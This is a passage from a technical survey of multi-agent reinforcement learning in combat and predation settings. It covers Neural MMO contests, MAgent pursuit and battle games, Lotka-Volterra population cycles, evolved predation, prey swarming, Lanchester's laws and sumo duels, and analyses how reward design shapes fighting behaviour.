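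Among the other leading teams, doublez avoided unnecessary fights, while passerby attacked more and survived less. *Neural MMO Challenge* (2022), the organisers' slides of the results, lists realikun first, a team called last order second and doublez third. Doublez therefore did very well while avoiding needless fights, even though the scoring rule rewarded every kill. Passerby is not among the five names listed, although Liu and colleagues treat it as one of the top three, so it may have had another name on the leaderboard.

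The built-in opponents also fought in different ways, as the names "reckless", "ruthless" and "coward" suggest. A policy with a single habit should struggle against such a mixture, because an agent that chases everyone will waste time on cowards that run away, and one that relies on being left alone will do badly against opponents that hunt it. This had been a problem at IJCAI, where some entries ranked high against the built-in opponents of the first two stages but lost their lead against other entrants. The organisers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the policies had learned to beat particular opponents and played less well against new ones.

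Comparing the two 2022 contests does not establish that survival points discourage fighting more than unlimited kill points encourage it, because version 1.6 also changed combat. Each of the three combat styles now did 1.5 times as much damage to specialists in one of the others. Weapons used up ammunition, which fighters had to keep replacing. Holding a tool gave a large defence bonus, which was meant to let gatherers escape from poorly equipped attackers. Any of these changes could have made agents more cautious even under the old scoring. A fair comparison would train the same networks in one version of the game, once with each scoring rule.

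### NeurIPS 2023: individual tasks

In the fourth contest, which had no teams, each agent received its own task at the start of a match, such as travelling to a certain place, acquiring an item or defeating other agents. The entry whose agents completed the largest share of their tasks won. There were no general points for kills, so an agent with a trading task, for example, benefited from killing a neighbour only if doing so helped it survive or get what it needed.

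Killing also had different consequences in the two stages of the evaluation. In the qualifying stage, a single policy controlled all 128 agents, so every kill cut short the task of another agent from the same entry and could lower that entry's score. In the final, each of nine policies controlled 14 agents. Only 13 of an agent's 127 neighbours shared its policy, and killing any of the others did not lower its entry's score. A policy that killed indiscriminately would therefore look worse in the qualifying stage than in the final, even if it behaved the same way in both.

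Choe and colleagues found that entries whose agents lived longer also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings across 86 submissions. This does not show that avoiding fights led to success, since agents that are good at finding food will live longer and have more time for their tasks. The figure also comes from the qualifying stage, where killing shortened the lives of the entry's own agents. In a match against other entries, an aggressive entry's agents might live longer by killing their competitors.

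The final partly supports that doubt. The top entry, from the team Takeru, completed 17.1% of its tasks among copies of itself and 25.2% among the other finalists. The entry of Yao Feng, the co-winner, rose from 16.6% to 24.9%. Choe and colleagues explain that strong opponents can get in the way of tasks. In the final, these two policies faced mostly weaker agents instead of 127 strong copies of themselves. By the same reasoning, the organisers' baseline policy should have done worse in the final, where it met stronger agents, but its score rose slightly, from 6.0% to 6.4%. The final used different maps, which may account for some of the change, and the scores do not show whether opponents got in the way by attacking or by taking resources.

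Entrants could choose their own training rewards, and the winners treated fighting in different ways. Jianming Gao and Yunkun Li, who made up Takeru, tried to discourage their agents from damaging other players so that the agents would live longer. They also tried extra rewards for attacking or harvesting in tasks that needed those skills. Neither approach significantly improved results. Feng directly rewarded agents for the damage they inflicted and for gaining health, experience, armour and gold.

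Both winning entries gave some reward for damage, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Takeru's final policy also trained with a reward that encouraged agents to cause game events, including damage. Agents could damage the game's scripted characters as well as other players. Feng barred agents from attacking the neutral characters after finding that such attacks often got the agents killed.

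A third prize winner, Saidinesh Pola, gave agents a bonus of 0.00056 for killing an enemy and 0.01 for harvesting an item. An agent would have to kill about 18 enemies to earn as much as it did from one harvest. A bonus that small probably had little effect on how often agents fought.

These reports come from the few entrants who won prizes, out of more than 200 participants and submissions. The entrants changed their networks, training settings and rewards together, and mention failed ideas only briefly. Feng, who used an explicit damage reward, tied with Takeru, who didn't. A policy could therefore win either way, but the tie doesn't show what the damage reward contributed to Feng's entry.

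Entrants may also have trained their agents for the wrong objective. Kun Zhang, whose training rewards accidentally included one for dying, tried to maximise a total score and learned only near the end that the contest counted completed tasks. Zhang had borrowed parts of the reward design of realikun, the aggressive winner of the year before. The rewards Zhang adopted include bonuses for health and task progress but none for kills, though realikun's full design may well have included a kill bonus.

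The conference's announcement, *The NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023), described three planned tracks, including one for designing sequences of training tasks. After losing 90% of the computing and technical support they had been promised, the organisers effectively dropped that track and rewrote the evaluation while the contest was running.

This seems to have been the last competition in the series. Suarez calls it the "fourth and final competition" in the 2024 thesis, and Choe and colleagues mention no successor in their August 2025 paper on its results.

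## Predation and pursuit

A predator lives off other agents, while a rival competes with them for food. In Gathering, an agent gains most if the rival it tags never returns, but a predator that ate all its prey would starve. In the earlier formula for the value of a kill, $K$, nearly all of a predator's benefit comes from the loot, $\ell$. The gain per step from the victim's absence, $g$, is zero or negative because fewer prey remain to breed.

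An agent can be both predator and rival to another, as in Neural MMO, where a kill provides food and removes a competitor. Most studies of predation avoid this overlap by making predators and prey separate kinds of agent with opposing rewards.

### Rewards for holding prey

MAgent's pursuit game has dedicated predators, unlike its battle and foraging games. The predators that Zheng and colleagues trained learned to trap a prey together, and could then collect a reward at every step for attacking it.

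Farama Foundation's *Adversarial Pursuit* documents the maintained version of the game, in which 25 predators chase 50 prey for up to 500 steps. When a predator tags a prey, the predator gains 1 point and the prey loses 1 point. The predator also loses 0.2 points for every attempt, so trying is worthwhile if more than one attempt in five succeeds. The predators are larger and much slower than the prey, so they have to work together to trap them.

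A predator rewarded for each hit can earn more by holding its prey than by killing it. A predator that keeps tagging a trapped prey earns 0.8 points per step. Suppose it could instead kill the prey for a single reward, but would then need 20 steps to trap another. Ignoring discounting, the kill would have to earn more than 16 points to be the better choice.

The predators in the maintained version never face that choice, however, because tagging does no damage. They learn to hold prey but cannot kill it. Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* also rewards contact, giving a slow pursuer 10 points each time it collides with a faster agent.

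Hunger can make killing necessary. In Farama Foundation's *Tiger Deer*, a tiger starts with 10 health, loses 0.1 per step and regains 8 by eating a deer, so it dies after 100 steps without a meal. However, it earns points only by attacking a deer in the same step as another tiger. A deer has 5 health and loses 1 per attack, so two tigers attacking it every step should kill it on the third, for 3 points each. They could make the deer last longer by pausing while it recovers, but they would starve if they never killed one. A tiger needs about five deer to survive all 500 steps.

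Designers can also put most of the reward on the capture. In another pursuit game from the Farama Foundation, pursuers earn 5 points by default for catching an evader and 0.01 for tagging one. Tagging an evader on each of 500 steps would earn 5 points, the same as one catch.

### Cycles in predator and prey numbers

*A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) simulates a world in which both predators and prey breed and die. Unlike the previous games, it can therefore show what happens to the prey population when predators hunt too well. The simulation starts with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey scattered over a map of 1,000 × 1,000 squares. Each predator starts with a health of 1, loses 0.01 per step, and recovers health by eating.

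A group of predators catches a prey when enough of its members are within a set distance of the prey, with no attack action needed. If several groups qualify, the largest gets the prey and its members share it equally, so a larger group is more likely to win but each member gets less. All the predators share one Q-network, which keeps learning while the simulation runs. The network also receives a code identifying the individual, so two predators in the same situation can act differently. The prey breed at a fixed rate, and Yang and colleagues describe no learning by the prey.

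The two populations rose and fell in repeating cycles. As predators learned to hunt, they multiplied and ate the prey faster than it could breed. Many predators then starved, and the prey recovered.

Yang and colleagues compare this with the *Lotka-Volterra equations*, a standard model in population biology. With $p$ for the number of prey and $q$ for the number of predators, the equations are

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,p - b\,p\,q, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = c\,p\,q - m\,q$$

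The prey grow by $ap$ per step when nothing eats them. Predators eat $bpq$ prey per step, because the two meet at a rate proportional to the product of their numbers. These meetings also feed the predators and add $cpq$ to their population, while $mq$ predators die per step.

The prey population stays constant when there are $a/b$ predators, and the predator population stays constant when there are $m/c$ prey. The predators multiply as long as there are more prey than that, so they peak when the prey have fallen back to $m/c$, about a quarter of a cycle after the prey peak. When the swings are small, a cycle lasts $2\pi/\sqrt{am}$ steps.

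Yang and colleagues fitted the equations to two simulations with different prey birth rates. The last three columns of the table follow from their fitted values.

| Prey birth rate | Fitted $a$ | Fitted $m$ | Prey at balance | Predators at balance | Length of a small cycle (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.0067 | 0.0010 | 1,640 | 17,900 | 2,400 |
| 0.010 | 0.0086 | 0.0012 | 1,270 | 24,100 | 2,000 |

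Faster-breeding prey supported more predators but did not become more numerous themselves, much as in the evolving predator-prey world with faster food regrowth.

The equations seem to capture the general shape of the cycles but not the details of the simulation. The fitted $m$ implies that half of the predators would still be alive after nearly 700 steps without prey, but a predator with its starting health starves after 100. Predators can store unlimited food, which may explain the gap. Yang and colleagues describe the lag between the two populations inconsistently. They put it at 90°, or a quarter of a cycle, but say that one population peaks when the other is at its lowest, which would be half a cycle.

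Yang and colleagues argue that the predators' learning is essential to the cycles. They moved predators trained at the lower prey birth rate into the world with the higher rate. The cycles resumed after a period of adjustment if the predators kept learning. When learning was turned off, the predators died out and the prey multiplied without limit, apparently because prey filled so much of the map that predators could no longer form groups to hunt.

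That experiment shows that these predators had to adapt to a new world. It doesn't show that cycles require learning, and the Lotka-Volterra equations produce cycles without it. A better test would be to stop the predators from learning further while keeping them in the world where they had trained. Letting the prey learn would also be useful, as in *Co-Evolution of Predator-Prey Ecosystems by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where both sides train against strong replies to their current behaviour. The resulting behaviour was fairly close to findings from ecology.

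### Hunting alone or in groups

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues offered the predators two kinds of prey: "rabbits", which a single predator could catch, and "sheep", which only a group could catch. The researchers kept the number of predators constant by making them immortal. Whenever prey ran low, they added more, alternating between sheep and rabbits each time.

The share of predators in groups dropped almost to zero right after each batch of rabbits was added. It rose slightly as the supply of rabbits ran out, then sharply when sheep were added. The pattern was the same with 10,000 predators and with two million on a map 100 times larger. Predators cooperated when it benefited them, even though they received no reward simply for being in a group.

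The predators may have adjusted by learning a new habit after each delivery, or by learning once to join groups when they saw sheep and leave them when they saw rabbits. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but continuing the deliveries with learning switched off would.

### Predation without a reward

In the pursuit task and in Yang and colleagues' world, predators hunt because the designers gave them that role and rewarded them for it. Bejjani and colleagues assigned no roles and gave no rewards. In their simulation, an agent that collects enough resources can produce a child, whose neural network is a copy of its parent's with small random changes. Networks that help agents survive and breed become more common. The largest worlds, of 1,024 × 1,024 squares, held over 60,000 agents at once.

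Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. An attack kills every agent in the 3 × 3 square in front of the attacker. Each victim's resources fall to the ground where it died, and the killer has to walk there and eat them before another agent does.

Bejjani and colleagues inferred predation from how often agents attacked and how many they killed per attack, but did not measure how much of their victims the killers ate. Killing might also benefit an agent by reducing competition for food, so these figures can't distinguish predators from rivals.

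The number of kills per attack also depends on crowding. The table compares the reported averages with a rough estimate of the kills per attack if agents and attacks were both placed at random on the map.

| World size (squares) | Sighted agents: kills per attack | Expected at random | Blind agents: kills per attack | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
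| 256 × 256 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Sighted agents killed only about a third more per attack than the random baseline. This ratio may understate their aim, because they seem to keep apart, which leaves fewer victims within reach. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where almost any attack would hit someone. In one of the 256 × 256 worlds, blind agents averaged more than one kill per attack.

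In the 512 × 512 worlds, sighted agents aimed better than blind agents but killed less often, because they attacked on 1.5% of steps, compared with 4.5% for blind agents. Multiplying these rates by kills per attack gives roughly 11 kills per 1,000 steps lived for sighted agents and 17 for blind ones.

Two further experiments give stronger evidence that the attacks served a purpose. When Bejjani and colleagues reduced the agents' field of view from 7 × 7 squares to 3 × 3, the agents behaved much like blind ones, while widening it to 9 × 9 made little difference. When the researchers halved the damage of an attack, so that a kill took two hits, agents attacked considerably less often and the population grew. Weaker attacks did not in themselves force agents to attack less often, so the fall in attacks suggests that evolution had favoured attacking because it killed.

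Sighted agents attacked and killed at all four world sizes, so predation did not require a large world. The evidence that some behaviours need a large scale comes mainly from "mining", in which agents walk inland from the water to collect biomass and then find their way back, and those experiments did not include attacking. In the main comparison, on a beach with four runs at each size, agents with a compass evolved mining in every world of 256 × 256 or more and in two of the four 64 × 64 worlds, the smallest size. A larger world therefore made mining more reliable but was not necessary for it. Agents without a compass rarely mined on that terrain at any size.

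Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world offers anything beyond the extra chances for a lucky mutation that many small worlds would also provide. They compared four worlds of 512 × 512 with 64 worlds of 128 × 128, which have the same total area and started with the same total number of agents. Agents with a compass learned to mine in all four large worlds, and none of those populations died out, whereas many of those in the small worlds did. Large worlds therefore seem to help populations last long enough to develop difficult behaviours.

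Experiments with assigned roles can show how predators hunt and when they cooperate, but not whether agents would start preying on each other unprompted. The evolved worlds provide better evidence on that question, because every agent could live on free resources and many killed anyway. But the designers supplied an attack that kills instantly and a rule that leaves the victim's resources for others to eat. The experiment with weaker attacks shows how much the result depends on such choices.

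### How prey respond

Prey can also learn, and one common response is to bunch together. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained predators that gained a point for each collision with a prey, and prey that lost one. Moving and turning carried a small penalty. The prey got no reward for staying together, but on a map without edges they learned to move as a herd. This confirms a result from *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (2023).

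To study how the trained prey responded to predators, Mi and colleagues placed an imaginary prey at each point on the map and recorded how the policy would turn it. The responses changed abruptly along the lines equally far from the two nearest predators. The prey in the simulation gathered on these lines and followed them when the predators moved. The Neural MMO researchers had earlier used a similar method, moving an imaginary neighbour around an agent.

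This suggests that the herd may be a by-product of each prey avoiding predators on its own. If two predators are 10 units apart, a prey on the line between them is 5 units from each at the midpoint and closer to one of them anywhere else on that line. Prey that each try to stay as far as possible from the nearest predator will therefore go to the same place, even if being in a group doesn't protect them. Training a single prey against the same predators would show whether it goes there too.

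The prey also moved in the same direction when there were no predators, but then they did not draw closer together, so alignment alone is not evidence of defence. Clustering isn't always defensive either. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026), agents that only search for food learn to cluster, with no reward for approaching each other.

Whether bunching protects prey depends on how many animals an attack can kill. In a group of ten, each animal has a 10% chance of being the victim if the predator takes only one, but the group offers no such protection if the predator can take everything within reach. In Bejjani and colleagues' simulations, an attack killed every agent in a 3 × 3 square, and sighted agents almost never formed clusters.

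van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina (2026), in *Boids of a Feather Flock Together*, also used a predator that can catch several prey at once. They evolved flocks of 100 prey against four hunting strategies, scoring each flock by how many members survived. The prey could combine flocking with three kinds of escape: turning aside, fleeing directly away from the predator, and zigzagging.

A predator that aimed at the centre of the flock caught very few prey because there was usually no animal at that exact point. Prey facing it relied more on individual escape and kept a looser formation. A predator that chased the nearest prey was the most dangerous, and even after evolution only about 60% of the flock survived. In three of five trials against it, the best flock ignored the predator and flew straight ahead in its starting formation. Because the prey were evenly spaced, the predator could eat only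 one at a time, and the simulation ended before it had eaten them all.

That tactic depends on the set-up. Every simulation started with the prey in the same evenly spaced formation and stopped after a fixed time. Ignoring the predator would probably work much less well with a random starting arrangement or a longer hunt. The score also counted survivors in the whole flock, so a prey lost nothing by being eaten if its behaviour helped enough of the others to survive. The prey trained by Mi and colleagues lose points individually, which gives each a reason to save itself at the others' expense.

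## Battles between armies of learned agents

The two armies in MAgent's battle game are identical, unlike predators and prey, which have different roles. Researchers have used the game mostly to compare training methods, and a common test has 64 agents on each side. In the Farama Foundation's *Battle*, the maintained version, each side has 81 agents on a 45 × 45 grid.

On each step, an agent stays put, moves to one of 12 nearby squares or attacks one of the eight squares around it. It has 10 health, loses 2 per hit, recovers 0.1 per step and does not return after dying. A lone attacker needs six hits in a row to kill an opponent at full health, because the target recovers enough between hits to survive the fifth.

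The armies also start close together. *SCoUT* (2026), a study of communication in large groups of agents, places the two formations three squares apart and lets agents move two squares per step, so agents that act at random early in training will run into enemies almost at once.

### What a kill is worth

The middle column of the table gives the default rewards listed in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018). The maintained version lists slightly different rewards, though both lists may describe the same code.

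| Event | 2018 list | Maintained version |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | −0.005 | −0.005 on every step |
| Hitting an enemy | +0.2 | +0.1 (0.2, less 0.1 for attacking) |
| Attacking an empty square | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Killing an enemy | +5 | +5 |
| Being hit | −0.1 | 0 |
| Dying | −0.1 | −0.1 |

An agent that kills one enemy and then dies gains 5 points and loses 0.1, for a net gain of 4.9. If it landed all six hits itself and took six in return, its total is about 5.5 under either list, before the small penalty for moving. Trading one life for another therefore earns an agent a large net reward, even though it gives neither army an advantage in numbers.

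Death also has a larger indirect penalty, since a dead agent can't make any more kills. But Yang and colleagues trained their Q-learning agents with a discount factor of 0.95, which makes later kills worth much less. An agent that could safely kill one enemy every 20 steps forever would value those kills at only about 2.8 points, less than it would get from making one kill now and dying.

Two armies earn more in total by fighting than by avoiding each other. In a 400-step round, an agent that moves on every step and never meets an enemy ends with −2 points. In *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren (2020) ran about 136,000 matches between trained armies of 64 agents. The published kill totals imply that an army lost about 53 agents per match on average. At that rate, the rewards for kills and penalties for deaths add up to about 4 points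 per agent. In Gathering, by contrast, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma in which both would be better off if neither attacked.

The penalty for attacking is a weak deterrent. The Farama Foundation says it is meant to discourage attacks on empty squares. In the maintained version, an attack that cannot kill earns a net reward on average if it hits more than half the time. An attack that would kill if it hit needs only a 2% chance of hitting to do so.

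Fighting in this game is therefore written into the reward, and a trained army's readiness to attack shows only that training worked.

### Training a whole army

With 21 possible actions per agent, an army of 64 has about $4 \times 10^{84}$ possible combinations of actions at each step, too many for any method to estimate a value for each one.

All the agents in an army usually share one network. Each agent still acts on its own view of the nearby squares, so agents in different places act differently. Sharing also gives the network 64 examples to learn from at each step of play instead of one. Zheng and colleagues also gave the network a code for each agent's identity, like the one in the million-agent predator-prey simulation.

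Sharing a network does not give an agent its neighbours' next actions. The agent can treat its neighbours as part of the environment, but the environment then keeps changing as they learn. Yang and colleagues' *mean-field* method instead gives each agent a summary of its neighbours' actions. The name comes from physics, where a similar approximation replaces many interacting particles with their average effect.

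The method first assumes that the value of an agent's action $a$ is an average over pairs, with one term for each of its $n$ neighbours. It then replaces all the neighbours with a single average one:

$$\frac{Q(s,a,b_1) + \dots + Q(s,a,b_n)}{n} \approx Q(s,a,\bar b), \qquad \bar b = \frac{b_1 + \dots + b_n}{n}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $b_1$ to $b_n$ are the neighbours' actions, and $\bar b$ is their average. Each action is a list of 21 numbers, with a 1 for the chosen action and zeros elsewhere, so that actions can be averaged. If three of an agent's four neighbours attack to the right and one moves back, the average has 0.75 in the place for attacking right and 0.25 in the place for moving back. The average has the same length regardless of the number of neighbours.

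The approximation works because the differences between the neighbours' actions and their average add up to zero. If the value were linear in each neighbour's action, replacing the actions with their average would cause no error. The error comes from curvature, and it should be small when the value changes smoothly and the neighbours are alike.

Each agent needs to know the average action before it chooses, but that average depends on what everyone chooses, so the agents use the average from the previous step. Training corrects the estimates as in ordinary Q-learning, except that the value of the next situation is an average over the actions that the agent and its neighbours are likely to take there.

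Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates settle at a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. One condition is that the game at every step has a special kind of equilibrium, such as one that is best for everybody. They call this a strong constraint, but found that their method worked without it in practice.

The average discards some information that matters in a fight. An agent can see where its neighbours are, but it cannot tell from the average which of them are attacking.

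### Win rates in 2018 and 2020

In 2018, Yang and colleagues trained armies with four learning methods for 2,000 rounds of self-play, then had them fight each other. Mean-field Q-learning did best, followed by ordinary Q-learning, which was well ahead of both versions of *actor-critic*, a method in which one network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. The ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents.

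Ren repeated the comparison with settings intended to be the same, training each method three times. This time actor-critic ranked first. Ren also added two methods that replace the plain average with a weighted one, so some neighbours count more than others. The table shows each method's share of wins against a pool of all the trained armies, averaged over its three runs.

| Method | Armies start in two camps | Agents start at random positions |
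|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic, weighted average | 74.7% | 93.9% |
| Actor-critic, no average | 71.9% | 57.6% |
| Actor-critic, plain average (mean-field) | 69.1% | 46.0% |
| Q-learning, plain average (mean-field) | 35.6% | 6.6% |
| Q-learning, weighted average | 25.5% | 69.3% |
| Q-learning, no average | 21.0% | 22.6% |

The three runs of each method gave nearly the same win rates, so lucky training is unlikely to explain Ren's ranking. Differences in code might explain why it contradicts the 2018 ranking. The mean-field average helped Q-learning in both studies when the armies started in camps, but it did not help actor-critic in Ren's tests.

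All the armies had trained in camps. When Ren scattered the agents at random, mean-field Q-learning fell from 35.6% to 6.6%, below Q-learning without an average. The armies seem to have learned to fight in a particular formation more than to fight in general. An agent in formation can probably infer which way the army is moving from the average action of its neighbours, but scattered neighbours may be moving in all directions, which makes the average of little use.

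### Why a numerical lead grows

Zheng and colleagues report that self-play produced encirclement and guerrilla warfare. Yang and colleagues saw agents learn to chase enemies and cooperate to kill them. *F2A2* (2020) tests another training method on armies of 12 to 256 agents. It describes agents at the rear exploring because they cannot reach the enemy, groups splitting off to chase escaping opponents, and large forces surrounding smaller ones. These are descriptions of example games, without counts of how often each tactic appears.

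A model from the First World War helps to explain why such tactics work. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed it in 1916 for armies that shoot at each other with aimed fire. If $A$ and $B$ are the numbers still fighting, and each member of the two armies eliminates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ enemies per step respectively, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

So $\alpha A^2 - \beta B^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. This is Lanchester's *square law*, under which an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to each member's skill. Doubling an army makes it four times as strong, because it makes twice as many attacks and can absorb twice as many.

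Suppose 64 agents meet 48 equally skilled ones, and both sides fight to the end. The square law gives the following course:

| Smaller army | Larger army | Ratio | Larger army's losses since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 64 | 1.3 | |
| 36 | 55.6 | 1.5 | 8.4 |
| 24 | 48.7 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 12 | 44.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 42.3 | | 1.7 |

The larger army loses more than eight agents while killing the first 12 enemies, but fewer than two while killing the last 12. It finishes with 42 survivors, although it started with only 16 more agents than its opponent.

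If each agent can instead fight only one opponent at a time, losses are equal and the larger army finishes with 16 survivors. This is Lanchester's *linear law*. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand combat and to indirect fire at an area, and the square law to direct fire.

MAgent's battle game should fall somewhere between the two. Several agents can attack the same enemy, but only from neighbouring squares, so agents behind the front line must wait for a place to open up. The square law should fit the Farama Foundation's *Combined Arms* variant better, because some of its agents can attack from farther away.

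Encirclement lets more agents reach the enemy. In a block of 8 × 8 agents, only the 28 on the edge can attack, while an army surrounding the block can attack from 36 squares. The advantage grows as the block shrinks, and a block of four agents can be attacked from 12 squares.

Concentrating attacks on one target also helps, because a wounded agent hits as hard as a healthy one. Two agents that attack the same enemy kill it in three steps and need three more to kill the next. If they attack separate enemies, both enemies die on the sixth step, so the total time is the same but one enemy makes twice as many attacks.

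This may only look like teamwork, because the game rewards agents individually. If the 5 points go to the agent that lands the last hit, agents have the same reason to join a fight late as in the NeurIPS 2022 contest.

A smaller army can beat a larger one by massing its agents and fighting the enemy in parts. Five agents that meet six at once should lose. If they meet three first, the square law predicts that $\sqrt{25-9} = 4$ will survive, and when those four meet the other three, between two and three will survive. By the same reasoning, a locally outnumbered group has reason to retreat and rejoin its army. Retreating only to heal is slow, since an agent takes 20 steps to recover from a single hit.

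### Whether learned armies follow the law

Nobody seems to have tested whether learned armies obey the square law. The usual matches can't show whether they do, because both armies start with the same number of agents and the result depends on skill.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work. It uses a measure of local numerical advantage, motivated by Lanchester's model, in learned battles of five agents against six. Under Lanchester's square law, each of the five would have to be 44% more effective than an opponent to break even in an open fight. This measure can show whether agents gang up on opponents, but not whether losses follow the square law.

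*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that trained teams of simulated aircraft did better in larger battles. It suggests this is because losing one aircraft hurts a small team more. Under the square law, in which a team's strength is proportional to the square of its size, one loss leaves a team of two with 25% of its opponents' strength and a team of five with 64%. But both sides run this risk, so larger teams may help mainly by making luck less important, which favors the better side.

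Other studies apply the law to armies that do not learn. *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) combines it with a rule for choosing targets to predict fights in the strategy game StarCraft. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), two swarms wear each other down, but fixed equations control their movements.

Research on ants suggests that a good test of Lanchester's laws would fit them to the course of a battle. According to *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* (2013), earlier studies had found both laws consistent with ant fights but had not done this. They relied on indirect evidence, such as the number and size of the ants.

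Such a test would be easy to run with learned armies. Researchers could have copies of one trained policy fight at 64 against 48 and at 64 against 32, and record the number alive on each side at every step. The square law predicts 42 and 55 survivors, and the linear law predicts 16 and 32. The policy should also train with unequal armies, since Ren's results show how badly some armies do when the starting conditions change.

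### Other rewards and newer simulators

No published experiment seems to change only the attack or death reward in this game, either. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) rewards each kill with 200 points instead of 5 in battles between armies of 25, and the army with more survivors wins. If each army loses one agent, an agent that made a kill earns 200 points, but its army's lead stays the same. All the armies trained with the higher reward, so comparing them does not show what effect it had.

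A rough calculation suggests that the death penalty would matter more. Let $p$ be the chance that an attack ends in a kill, $q$ the chance that the attacker dies, and $d$ the penalty for dying. Leaving aside hits and later rewards, attacking pays when

$$5p > dq$$

An agent should accept up to 50 deaths per kill at the default penalty of 0.1 per death, but only one at a penalty of 5. Erickson's agents fought less when the penalty for dying was higher, though they played a different game that also rewarded mining.

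Recent work has focused on training larger armies. MAgent could already simulate a million agents in 2017, so learning has been more of an obstacle than simulation. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains thousands of agents from recorded play. Its method plans 100 steps at a time in a battle of 1,000 steps, and handles each army separately because it assumes that all the agents it controls have the same reward. *SCoUT* tests its communication method on several army sizes, always against an opponent pretrained with Q-learning.

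Softmax's *Magent Battle*, an online contest based on the maintained version of the game, reduces the number of decisions. Each army of 81 has a single AI commander, which gives one order to each of nine squads every 20 steps, and a fixed program turns the orders into moves and attacks. The army with more soldiers standing at the end wins. Losing one soldier to kill one doesn't change the lead, and a commander that is one soldier ahead can win by avoiding further fighting. The default rewards would give its soldiers no reason to avoid it.

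## Sumo and other physical duels

A fighter in a physical duel loses when its body ends up on the ground, outside the ring or on the wrong side of a line. The fighters have no health, unlike the agents in MAgent's battle game.

### Four games

Bansal and colleagues built four games for two agents. The fighters are either humanoids or four-legged "ants", which have only eight motorised joints.

| Game | Aim | Final reward |
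|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Cross to the far side before the opponent | Winner +1,000, loser −1,000, both −1,000 if neither arrives |
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to cross, and a blocker tries to stop it | Runner ±1,000. Blocker +1,000 for success on its feet, 0 for success after falling, −1,000 for failure |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or force it out of the ring | Winner +1,000, loser −1,000, both −1,000 for a draw |
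| Kick and Defend | A kicker tries to score past a keeper | ±1,000, plus 500 for a successful keeper that touched the ball and 500 if it is still standing |

Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass use the same track, so comparing them shows how behavior changes when one agent has a different aim. In Run to Goal, the humanoids mostly avoided each other. In You Shall Not Pass, the agent that had to stop the other learned to block with a raised hand, and the runner eventually learned to duck under it. The comparison is imperfect because the blocker also had a different reward early in training, and the researchers did not count collisions.

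The agent's body also seems to matter, since ants did block and topple each other in the race. A humanoid that runs into its rival may itself fall, but contact is probably less risky for an ant because it is lower and has four legs.

### Draws that count as losses

In sumo, a draw costs as much as a defeat. If $p$ is an agent's chance of winning, its expected reward without discounting is

$$1000p - 1000(1-p) = 2000p - 1000$$

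Only the chance of winning matters, so even an agent with a 5% chance of winning a fight should start one. If a draw were worth 0, an agent should fight only if it were more likely to win than lose.

Discounting weakens this effect because a penalty at the end of the match counts for less at the start. Bansal and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995. The table compares fighting immediately with waiting safely for a draw.

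| Steps until the time limit | Discounted value of a draw | Lowest chance of winning that makes a fight worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −82 | 46% |
| 200 | −367 | 32% |
| 50 | −778 | 11% |
| 10 | −951 | 2% |

With 500 steps left, the agent should be almost as cautious as if draws carried no penalty, but near the end it should attack at almost any odds. The sumo agents could observe the time remaining, so they could have learned to wait and then charge, but the paper does not report when they attacked. The table also understates the risk of waiting, since the opponent may attack first.

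The penalty did not eliminate draws. Judging by the published win rates, 8–28% of matches between humanoids from different training schemes had no winner, as did 18–29% of those between ants. These may not all have been standoffs, because a match also counted as a draw if a fighter fell before its opponent had touched it.

### Learning to stand, then to fight

Bansal and colleagues gradually replaced the early reward for standing and moving with the result of the match:

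$$r_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,R_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the movement reward at step $t$, and $R_t$ is the result of the match, which is zero until the last step. The weight $\alpha$ falls steadily to 0 over 500 rounds of training, or about 205 million steps of play. In Kick and Defend, this takes 1,000 rounds.

Fading the movement reward was important. When the researchers kept it and added the match result to it, the sumo agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre. Agents trained with the fading reward beat them comfortably.

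The size of the standing bonus helps to explain this. A humanoid earned 5 points per step for staying upright. Over a 500-step match, that bonus has a discounted value of about 918, or 837 after subtracting the discounted penalty for a draw. An immediate victory is worth 1,000, so fighting would be the better choice only with at least about a 92% chance of success, ignoring smaller terms such as the penalty for moving. A reward meant to prepare agents for combat can therefore make them avoid fighting if the reward stays in place too long.

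The best choice of practice opponents also differed between bodies. Humanoids did best when trained against versions from the more recent half of their opponent's history, but ants did best with versions from the whole history. Those ants won 50% of their matches against ants from the other schemes, compared with 34% for ants that had trained against only the newest version. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over.

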